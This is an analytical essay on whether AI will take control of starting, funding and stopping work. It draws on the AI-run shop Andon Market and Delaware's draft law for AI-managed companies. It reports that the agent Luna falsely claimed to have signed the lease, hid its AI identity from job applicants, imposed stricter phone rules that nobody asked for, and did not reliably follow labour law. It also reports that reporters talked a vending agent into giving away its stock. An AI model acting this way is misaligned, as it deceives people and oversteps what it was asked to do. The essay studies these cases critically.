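# AI succession and its limits: ownership law, energy, human vetoes and the need for human work

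## The succession claim and the four limits said to block it

AI succession is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will replace people and human organizations in deciding which work goes ahead and what resources it receives. It could happen by force, or gradually, as people hand over one decision after another because the machine is quicker or cheaper. Some AI researchers think it is inevitable, and a few of them look forward to it. Others argue that at least one of four limits will stop it: ownership law, the supply of energy, vetoes that people choose to keep, or tasks that still need people. The dispute is over whether people will still start, fund and stop work when machines do most of it.

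Starting, funding and stopping work are separate powers, as when a furniture company plans a new warehouse. The logistics manager sees sofas piling up in rented sheds and proposes a building on the edge of town. This is *initiating*, which means deciding that a piece of work will start and choosing its goal. The finance director finds the money, a plot and a builder. This is *resourcing*, which means assigning money, computing power, energy, materials or labour to a piece of work. The board can still turn the plan down, and the planning office, which has no power to order a warehouse, can halt the work after construction has begun. Both would be *vetoing*, which means refusing or stopping work that someone or something else has proposed or begun.

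Suppose the logistics manager's job goes to an AI agent, an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a payment account or a programming environment. The agent forecasts sales, picks the plot, collects the bids and sends the board a one-page summary with a button marked "approve". The board has the same right to decide as before. *Formal control* is this recognised right, which an owner, a board or a regulator may hold. *Effective control* is actual influence over the decision, whoever holds the right. How much effective control the directors keep depends on what they do before they press the button.

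Human vetoes may well do very little. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who work on the ethics of AI, think that routine approval gradually weakens effective control, according to *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, an article on the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy. A person who approves an agent's work has to reconstruct a process they did not run, which can be harder than doing part of the work. Approvers give later requests less attention than early ones and start to mistake fluent prose for correct results. They also lose the practice they need for rare hard cases. The three researchers draw on earlier experience with robots and self-driving cars, and propose requiring approvers to state their reasons and assumptions before consenting.

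### Sutton's four steps

The argument that succession is inevitable has a well-known defender in Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and won the 2024 Turing Award for it. He laid out his reasoning for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*:

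1. No government or organization gives humanity a single, dominant view of how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes from these that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel immediately accepted all four points. Sutton had made the same points in a speech in Shanghai in September 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

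Sutton's conclusion covers augmented humans as well as machines. The writer Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people who reject succession by AI still want "posthumans", transformed versions of themselves, to take over from the biological species. That would count as succession on Sutton's wording. But an augmented person who runs a company is still a person with a bank account and a vote, and the four limits mostly concern systems that have neither.

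Sutton also sets no date. He told an audience in Singapore that super-intelligent agents would take several decades, and that agents which design and replicate things unprompted would take longer still, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. So a limit that holds for only twenty years would not refute him.

### Whether to welcome it

Sutton thinks the outcome is good news. In the conversation with Patel, he describes four stages of the universe: dust and stars, then planets, then life, and now designed entities. He calls people, animals and plants replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. We can have children, for example, without knowing how their intelligence works. He says the makers of designed minds would understand them and be able to change them, and those minds would go on to design others. He thinks we can choose whether to regard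 them as our offspring or as strangers. He adds that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or nation states.

It is hard to tell how many people agree with him. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people think humans should get out of AI's way, but that they hold positions of great influence. In the same article, Max Tegmark recalls that at a birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. One recollection of party talk is weak evidence of anyone's plans. However, there was also an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested there that AI could be just a tool for people.

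Patel grants that succession is coming but does not think this settles how to feel about it. Kinship does not reassure him, because if we knew that the next generation of humans would be Nazis, we would worry about handing them power even though they were human. He also thinks that being unhappy with the present is no reason to accept any change on offer. A Russian in the 1900s who is tired of the tsar, for example, should ask what is coming instead. Patel proposes treating AI as parents treat children, giving it good values without scripting its life. Sutton replied by asking whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. He then said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which is hard to reconcile with his own argument. If change is voluntary, people can refuse it, and a refusal that can stop the change is a veto. Perhaps he only means that people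 will give up their powers willingly, but that is a prediction about what they will choose, and it could be wrong.

Other objections are about what would be lost. *Why I am not a successionist*, a post on a discussion forum, favors a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if that happens more slowly and produces less total value on some objective scale. Scott Alexander is more open to AI heirs, but in *Should The Future Be Human?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he makes this conditional on whether they would be conscious, be distinct individuals, and care about things like art and philosophy.

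In a milder future, usually called "handover", humanity survives but lets AI set its direction. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that people in San Francisco's AI circles commonly describe this as one of the better outcomes. She cannot see what democracy would mean in such a world, when most of humanity would have consented to it, or how people would remain useful to one another. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that consent is already missing, because a democratic process would start with whether to build such systems at all, and no one has voted on that.

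These are good reasons to dislike succession, but not to think that it won't happen. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but apart from not building superintelligent AI, every alternative he knows of seems to him worse or too unstable to last. Anyone who disputes the forecast has to show that one of the steps in Sutton's argument fails.

### The weak step

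The first three are hard to break from inside a single company or country. A binding world agreement would break the first, but Sutton would not welcome one. In a speech covered by BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he compared calls to pause AI, align it to people's goals or limit its computing power with attempts to control people through speech rules, tariffs and sanctions. So he both reports that humanity lacks a common position and wants to keep it that way.

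Sutton offered Patel no argument for the fourth step, the claim that power flows to the most intelligent, beyond calling it inevitable. At a University of Toronto conference in 2023, the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that the historical record contains virtually no instances of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, as Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* That is a decent reply to fears of extinction, but the more intelligent can gain power without exterminating anyone, as humans have over chimpanzees, which are still alive but have no say over what happens to their forests.

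Within human societies, though, the link is much looser. A brilliant engineer may spend a career working for the dull heir who owns the firm. So the fourth step looks plausible if AI is to us as we are to chimpanzees, but doubtful if AI enters a society that already has courts, payrolls and power companies. I think much of the disagreement about succession is over which comparison fits.

All four limits belong to the second picture. Each is offered as a reason why superintelligence, even if it exists, would not gain resources and power. An electricity shortage or a pause in training would also slow the third step, but Sutton's argument is compatible with a delay.

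The first limit is ownership law. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, but AI systems currently are not. The money in an AI agent's account therefore belongs to somebody else, who can go to court to get it back. Ownership doesn't depend on intelligence, so even a baby can inherit a shipping line. This limit is strong because the owner only has to hold the title and doesn't have to outthink the AI. Its weak point is that a company is a legal person, and an AI system might run one from the inside while people hold the shares.

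Energy is a different kind of limit because contracts and clever arguments cannot generate electricity. Computation needs electricity, and people own the power stations and decide who connects to the grid. According to *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, modern transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, but they are currently far less energy efficient. To do more, an AI system must therefore ask for more power, and whoever supplies it can see the request.

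Sutton himself is trying to change that. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that he has left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. This is still only a goal, but if he succeeds, an agent could run on so little power that refusing someone a grid connection would stop very little.

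Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports a *veto kept by choice*, a human right to refuse that people keep because they value having it, even where a machine would decide as well or better. In November 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces a post in which Amodei called it absurd to attribute such a view to him. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have promised better and faster decisions since antiquity. He doubts the promise, but argues that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, and that the same applies to government by AI.

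The human veto is the only one of the four limits that progress in AI would not weaken in principle, because it doesn't depend on machines being bad at anything. It does depend on people continuing to want it. An organization that keeps a human in every decision moves more slowly, and competition may push it to stop doing so. People could then lose their influence through many separate acts of delegation, without a coordinated takeover, a process known as gradual disempowerment. People may also want control and still lose it. Boaz Barak, an AI researcher who thinks people should retain control, expects them to lose it quickly on the current path, by Mowshowitz's account, and knows of no good way to set the cap on the speed of progress that his own plan requires.

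Amodei also separates AI "running the world" from AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is sound for a single task but less clear for the furniture company, where five years of warehouse orders, each a task in itself, make up the firm's strategy.

Another limit is work that still needs people. Such work can be a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of the whole process because the other steps cannot replace it. If the agent designs the warehouse in a minute but electricians need four months to wire it, an agent ten times cleverer would save almost no time. The electricians can charge a high price, and they can also refuse. In its strong form, this limit holds as long as the task is necessary and machines cannot do it, even if no law protects the work and nobody is determined to resist.

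Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a related case in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a conference keynote. Factory owners who swapped their steam engines for electric generators gained little until they rearranged the whole factory around electric power, which took 40 years and required new training, new ways of hiring and new labour laws. He expects AI to go the same way over a couple of decades, amplifying people more than replacing them, and thinks this reorganization has barely begun even in software. He makes an exception for some future discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Sutton both speak of decades, but they differ on who will be in charge at the end.

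People can also be needed without being in charge, just as an electrician can be indispensable to a warehouse and have no say in whether it should exist.

### What a limit can do

A limit *blocks* a transfer of control if AI systems cannot take over the power in question while the limit stands, however capable they become. If the planning office requires a human applicant who can explain the plan under questioning, and there is no way round the office, an agent cannot build the warehouse on its own authority. A limit *delays* the transfer if control still moves, but later, as when the agent's warehouse waits three years for a grid connection and then opens. A limit *changes the form* of the transfer if control moves by another route and leaves the old titles in place. For example, the agent cannot legally own the warehouse, so a company owns it, and the company's directors approve whatever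 the agent sends them.

The third outcome is easy to mistake for the first because formal control looks the same in both. One can tell them apart by examining an actual law or company decision and asking who can start the work, who pays for it and who can stop it. Each answer should identify the person or system whose choice makes a difference, whatever the documents say. The number of decisions a veto covers also matters, and one can model this for a rule such as a ban on dismissals by AI alone, of the kind California lawmakers have considered.

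The remaining question is how hard the limit would be to remove, and who would gain from removing it. Repealing a statute takes a majority, and a company with enough at stake can lobby for one. Supplying more electricity takes turbines, transformers and years of construction. A manager can stop reading the summary before pressing "approve" without any effort, and nobody outside the room would notice.

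## Andon Market: a shop managed by an AI agent

Andon Market, a small gift shop with an AI agent in charge, opened on Union Street in San Francisco in April 2026. It sells candles, books, games and its own branded sweatshirts. The agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's AI model Claude. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices, and hires and schedules the staff. The startup behind the shop, Andon Labs, earns its money by testing how AI models handle real-world tasks, according to *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a Bloomberg report syndicated in Accounting Today.

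Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs in 2023. They want to build organizations that work without humans in the loop, meaning people who check or approve what the AI does. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, calls the safety that such people provide "a mirage", though the company's own shop has several of them.

### The vending machines

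Andon Labs had already worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic published accounts of the project in June and December 2025. In the first phase, which lasted about a month, the model looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs restocked the fridge. The business's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model did not accept. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model for the job.

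For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer Claude models and gave the agent better records of its customers and costs, a web browser and an AI boss named Seymour Cash. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, and the agent gave about 80% fewer discounts. But the AI boss approved requests to go easy on a customer about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures that people had imposed, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before it promised anything.

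Outside Anthropic's office the agent did worse. The Wall Street Journal put one of the machines in its newsroom, where reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole inventory, including a PlayStation, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Petersson told NBC News, in *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, that the vending agents mostly failed to understand that they were close to bankruptcy and kept buying things. He thought Luna had a better idea of how much money it had.

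### Setting up the shop

Petersson and Backlund decided to open the shop. They signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, and got the permits. They also put $100,000 in a bank account for Luna and set the goal of turning a profit. Their team gave Luna a list of early priorities, such as ordering stock and hiring someone to run the shop from day to day.

Luna later told NBC News by email that its work included "signing the lease", which was false. Leah Stamm, the Andon Labs employee who dealt with Luna most, explained that some of the lease documents legally require a handwritten signature and a notary. The shop belongs to a company called Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs fully owns, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). This arrangement did not need a special legal form for AI-run companies,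 such as the one proposed in Delaware. Andon Labs is also the staff's formal employer and guarantees their pay.

After researching the neighbourhood, Luna settled on a "slow life" theme, chose the products and haggled with suppliers. It designed the logo, found a muralist on Yelp to paint it on the wall, and ordered the internet connection, rubbish collection and security system. It once booked a router delivery for 8 a.m. on a Sunday and only then asked Stamm to be there.

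Luna also ran the hiring. It wrote the job advert, set the pay and, by its own count, received more than 100 applications. It interviewed about 20 people by video call with its own camera off, and didn't mention that it was an AI unless they asked. When someone at Andon Labs asked why, Luna answered that telling candidates would confuse them and put good ones off. It rejected students who had no retail experience. Felix Johnson, who became the store lead, got Luna's first offer of $21 an hour raised to $24. The two other workers earned $22, and none of the three had health benefits, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report.

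The founders had told Luna to do most of this, in one way or another. The phone rule is the clearest example of Luna starting something on its own, since there is no sign that anyone asked for it. Luna can look at still images from the shop's security camera, and in one of them it saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour. It then wrote stricter rules on phone use into the staff handbook, which Petersson said felt "dystopian".

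### Who could overrule it

Petersson told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" up to a cap of about $100,000, but the reporter also learned that his team still approved significant purchases. He has also described Andon Labs' businesses as having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), which may be true of the greeting cards but not of the large purchases.

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, says that in one week the agent ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed consignment deals with artists and changed the staff schedule, all without prior human approval. According to the post, Luna consulted people it calls "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. Luna is an unreliable source, since it claimed to have signed the lease, and the post is also publicity for the shop. Still, the claim about small orders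 is plausible, because a human reviewer would probably have stopped the order for 1,000 toilet seat covers. They were meant for the staff bathroom, and Luna then listed them as merchandise.

Andon Labs also has a guardrail system that constantly compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. Lab staff can then step in through Slack, the messaging app Luna uses to talk to its workers. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), which draws on reporting by the German outlets t3n and Spiegel, reports that lab staff intervened several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the workers watched out for it themselves. Lab staff also had to work out how to pay workers for shifts that Luna had cancelled unexpectedly.

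A reporter from the local news site SFGATE, quoted on Slashdot, thought that humans still had to rubber-stamp any decision Luna made. That is an overstatement if Luna was ordering greeting cards by itself.

Some of the resistance came from the store lead. Luna sometimes sends him to the back room to check on something, and he doesn't always go, because nobody would be watching the shop floor. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. In an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted by Slashdot, he said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He also helped start the scheme under which local artists show their paintings in the shop, and Luna's role was limited to agreeing to it.

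Another employee called Luna "a damn near non-entity" in an interview for Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) and said the job was the easiest he had ever had.

### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired one of the workers. The company wrote in a blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), that as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts.

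The details make the decision to fire the worker look much less like Luna's own. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Stan (2026) recounts in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training but went no further. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, partly because Luna thought a conversation with a human would be best.

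Andon Labs started the process, and its question hinted at the answer. A manager whose employer asks whether someone who is late three times out of four is still a good fit can guess what the employer has in mind. Luna made the recommendation, but Andon Labs kept the right to refuse it. Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical. The company acknowledged that Luna had "needed a nudge from us".

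The admission is more credible because Andon Labs has reasons to exaggerate. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop other than marketing for the startup. In September the company opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents. An agent that forgets its own attendance policy is a poor advertisement for Pion, whereas a shop that made money under an agent's sole command would be an excellent one.

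If anything, Luna is too lenient with staff. In July, when Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, an employee wrote that they would be half an hour late, went silent, and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as no issue. By September there had been 27 late arrivals without a warning, according to etailment. Petersson likes the friendliness, but he has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. An owner who cares only about profit might therefore choose a harsher manager.

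### Takings and losses

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna said in April it could turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By then the shop had lost about $13,000. By mid-September, just over $60,000 of the $100,000 remained. Sales since the opening were about $20,000, and Luna's use of Claude had cost about the same. The SFGATE reporter, who visited around that time, also put the balance at $60,000 but thought sales were far below the cost of the AI. Several outlets have printed these numbers, but they probably all come from Andon Labs.

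Luna calculated in April that the shop needed to make around $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. The shop took in $20,000 over about five months, or roughly $130 a day, about a quarter of what it needed. The loss may also be larger than the drop in the bank balance. At $500 a day, five months of expenses would come to about $75,000, but the takings and the drop in the balance add up to only about $60,000. Unless Luna's estimate was too high, Andon Labs is probably paying some of the bills from elsewhere.

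Luna's mistakes explain some of this. It ordered far too many candles. It got the staff schedule so wrong in April that the shop had to close for three days. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25. While looking for a painter, it tried to hire someone in Afghanistan, probably because it couldn't work a drop-down menu.

However, the founders also made the shop hard to buy from. They left off the price tags to make customers talk to Luna, and customers must order sodas through a telephone receiver even if a clerk is standing at the counter. When the SFGATE reporter asked for an Olipop soda, Luna told him that the shop did not sell lollipops. A human manager might have lost money under these rules too, and there is no human-managed version of the shop for comparison.

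The closest comparison is Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona manages. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and that the baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report from November, says the café still made no profit after Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. After noticing in the summer that unsold pastries went to waste, Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether. Lunchtime customers found almost nothing to eat and left. Nobody had to approve this decision, which was bad management and apparently stood for months.

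### The Remote Labor Index

Two struggling businesses from one company are too little evidence to judge how good AI agents are at paid work in general. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published a broader test, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. Its 240 real freelance projects come mostly from people who work through the online marketplace Upwork, and include video animation, architectural drawings, game development and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the freelancer received, and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200.

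An agent gets the brief and the files and has to finish the project unaided. Human evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the human's. At launch, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Typical failures were corrupt files, missing parts and clearly unprofessional work. That score is more than a year old and agents have improved a great deal since, so it is a poor guide to what they can do now.

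In every project on the index, a human client has already decided what to make and how much to pay for it, so an agent could score 100% without starting or funding a project itself. Luna makes decisions about goals and money that no freelancer would get to make, though it makes many of them badly. A rising score would mean that fewer tasks need people, which weakens the bottleneck limit, but it would not show that anyone had given agents the right to make those decisions. The index also leaves out physical work, which is most of what Luna's employees do. Luna can't shelve stock, open the door in the morning or stop a shoplifter.

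### What the agent took over

Luna had real power inside the shop. It decided which goods to sell, whom to interview, which artist to commission and when to tighten the rules for staff. It also handled much of the day-to-day spending and scheduling. The painter who did the mural did not know at first that the client was an AI, and finished the job despite objecting to this.

The founders kept the decisions that made the agent's own possible. They chose to open a shop and set its goal of making a profit, which the agent, Luna, had no authority to change. They hold the lease, employ the staff and can replace the model Luna runs on. They can also overrule Luna whenever the guardrail alerts them or a worker complains.

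Ownership law prevented Luna from signing the lease but not from running the shop, so it changed the form of the transfer but blocked very little of it. Luna's need for people to do physical work is a firmer limit, although the clerks who do that work have no say over the budget.

The budget will also force the next big decision. The account has shrunk by about $8,000 a month, and at that rate it will be empty in the spring of 2027, with more than a year of the lease still to run. Luna can ask for more money, but only Petersson and Backlund can approve it.

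## Delaware's proposed AI company and the states that forbid AI ownership

Luna cannot own property, so whatever it earns at Andon Market belongs to the company that owns the shop. Anthropic supplies the model but has no claim on the shop's goods.

Ownership limits an AI agent only if an owner can tell it to stop, and company law may not guarantee that there is one. Some legal scholars think an American company can already operate with software in charge and no human owner. Delaware is considering a new type of company that an AI agent would officially manage. Several other states have instead declared that AI can't be a legal person.

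### Companies with no members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a common form for small American businesses. Its owners, called members, set its rules in an operating agreement. If the company fails, they normally lose only what they invested.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, believes that an LLC can carry on with no members at all. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he pointed out that Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without banks, makes it easier for software to earn and spend money by itself. He suggested the memberless LLC as a legal shell for software of this kind. He set out the method in *In the Company of Robots* (2021), and any person or company could use it:

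1. Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. This person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The person withdraws and leaves the company without members.

The remaining company is a legal person, and software makes its decisions. The AI still owns nothing, because the company holds the title. But nobody owns the company, so nobody has an owner's right to overrule the software or take the money back. The software could be as simple as a program that reorders stock whenever a shelf is empty.

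The third step is the doubtful one. LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company some time after its last member leaves, so the method needs a state where the operating agreement can override that rule. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in *Science*, Gervais and Nay (2023) argue that the legal system may be readier for AI agents than many people think. In a newspaper article, they gave the example of an LLC whose members have all died, which in some states can apparently exist without a human owner. They also noted that several states do not require humans to oversee an LLC's operations. This second claim is more modest, since a human can own a company that an AI runs. It is also the one that matters to most businesses, because their owners do not want to give them up.

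Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules for companies, Government Technology reported. Her objection applies to an agent acting alone, but Bayern's method starts with a human, who only has to be willing to leave the company.

Others expect judges to refuse. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, considers and rejects three reasons they might give. These are that his reading goes too far beyond legal experience, that robots might take over the world, and that the law exists to promote the rights of humans. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asked whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. The two differ little in day-to-day control, but only the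 second has members whom a court can find and question, any of whom may be able to ask it to dissolve the company.

Bayern also relies on the internal affairs doctrine, under which American courts generally settle questions about how a company governs itself by the law of the state where it was formed. If one state permits companies without humans, they can probably operate in the others too. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he adds that regulators would struggle to prevent such companies because there are so many jurisdictions and ways to set one up, though he concedes that everything in law is open to dispute. If he is right, how far ownership law can limit AI succession depends on the most permissive state.

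### What the Delaware draft would create

Delaware has more reason than most states to care whether AI can run companies, because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The state set up an AI commission in 2024, and a subcommittee then worked on a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which businesses are exempt from some rules. The result is a 36-page draft dated 2 June 2026, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It is laid out as a House bill, but the sponsor's name is blank.

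The draft would create a type of company called the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Each AIC has exactly one member, which supplies the money and designates an AI agent as manager. The agent runs the business without routine human supervision. The member also files a statement of the company's purpose, and the company has no power to act outside it.

Unlike Bayern's company, an AIC that loses its member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change that. One AIC also cannot be the member of another, which prevents a chain of AI-run companies from owning each other. But the member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and the draft does not require a human to own that LLC. It only requires the applicant to name an individual as its contact, so the officials who admit companies would have to ask who is behind the LLC.

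A committee with ten voting members decides which applicants to admit. Four are members because of the office they hold: the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court and the chair of the AI commission. The governor picks four more and the Secretary of State picks two. Approval takes six votes, and four legislators attend without a vote. Applicants list the state rules from which they want an exemption, but an agency that enforces one of those rules can refuse, and the committee cannot override the refusal. Nobody can appeal the committee's decision to admit or reject an applicant.

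Only companies and other organizations can apply, and an AIC in the trial can do business only with other organizations. Andon Market could not operate as an AIC, because its customers are individuals.

The member must put in enough cash at the start, and add more when necessary, to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to keep operating and pay its debts on time, and it must have enough capital for its line of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets. The draft leaves the minimum to the Secretary of State and gives no figure, although anyone the company harms depends heavily on that amount for protection.

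The agent must document everything it does in signed records. The member can read all of them and must keep them for at least two years after the trial. Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, has pointed to these logs as a safeguard and said that an attorney reviews them, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The June text does not provide for such a review. It also exempts the records that companies send to the state from public disclosure, so outsiders would mostly learn what the committee chose to publish.

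The draft presumes that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or could work out from its training. It also presumes that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions. The company therefore could not easily escape a lawsuit by arguing that a machine has no state of mind.

Officials could also stop an AIC much more easily than an ordinary company. The Secretary of State, or someone she designates, could suspend it at once and order it to dissolve if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its owner is breaking the law, going beyond the approved purpose or acting against the state's interests. The owner could appeal only to the committee. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve the company.

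The trial lasts 30 months, and each company has at most 24 months to complete its test. The act expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it, which leaves up to six months to start the trial.

An AIC can have any lawful purpose except banking, so it could trade shares or commodities if the committee admitted it. Delaware Public Media reported incorrectly that the draft excludes financial services in general.

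### Replacing the agent and taking out the money

The draft gives the agent no right to keep its job, and the member can in effect dismiss an agent that is doing the job, although no clause explicitly allows this. The member may change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training" at any time, and needs to amend the operating agreement only if the agreement's summary of the agent is no longer correct. Applicants must also swear that they have the technical ability to terminate the agent. When an AIC has no manager, the member must run the business itself and designate a new agent within 30 days. Together, these clauses would let an owner shut down one agent and install another the next day.

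Stopping a single deal is harder. Owning the company doesn't by itself make the member its agent, so the member can't cancel an order with a supplier in the company's name. It has to change the AI manager's instructions or switch the manager off. The draft doesn't protect any particular AI, but the member can't take over permanently, because a court has grounds to dissolve a company that has gone 30 days without an AI agent.

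By default, the member can also close the company at any time. But the draft does not list this among the rights that an operating agreement cannot change, so a member could apparently sign it away. A member who wanted to build something close to Bayern's company could start by doing that. The committee would probably notice, and the member would still have to be able to terminate the agent.

The member, or the agent on the member's behalf, may decide on a distribution, which is a payment from the company to its member. Only the member can receive a distribution, so the agent cannot pay profits to itself. A distribution must leave the company with the required capital, and a member who knowingly takes too much is personally liable for the excess. If the company closes, the member gets whatever is left after the creditors are paid.

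Under the June text, the company owns the assets, and only the member can decide to bring a lawsuit in the company's name. Some descriptions of the proposal differ from this text. The Fortune article *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) said that the AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* reported that the agent itself could own assets and file lawsuits.

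### The case for a supervised test

John Nay, who co-wrote the Science paper, founded Norm Ai, a company that encodes law and regulation into AI systems. Norm Ai leads what he and Patibanda-Sanchez call a public-private partnership to develop the framework for AICs. They argue that AI agents will do business whatever the states decide, and that a ban would probably fail. A legal form gives victims a definite entity to sue for damages and lets officials watch what the agents do. If the United States doesn't offer one, they expect the activity to move offshore or to anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court.

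This argument has a weakness, because someone who wants an AI-run company beyond the reach of the courts has no reason to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. Most applicants would be firms that intend to follow the rules, so the trial would provide little evidence about firms that don't. It could still help show how ordinary disputes are resolved, such as who pays when an agent orders the wrong goods.

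Governor Matt Meyer has defended the plan in much the same way, saying on a radio call-in show that AI-run companies are coming and that the state should put "some loose regulation" around them and keep some human control.

### The case against the liability shield

Most critics worry about who pays for harm. Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there is no overarching plan for dealing with the fallout from AI-governed companies. He hopes officials would keep hazardous firms out of the trial, but says the proposal doesn't make clear that they would. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called it a "solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that he expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to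 TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

Owners of ordinary companies already have limited liability, so critics need to show that Delaware's proposal would be worse. The best argument for this is that an AI-run company may have no human manager to hold responsible. If a human manager dumps solvent in a river, the victims can usually sue the manager as well as the company, and a prosecutor may be able to send the manager to prison. An AI manager has no savings and cannot go to prison. If the company has met its capital requirement and the owner has done nothing wrong, the victims may be able to recover only the company's own money.

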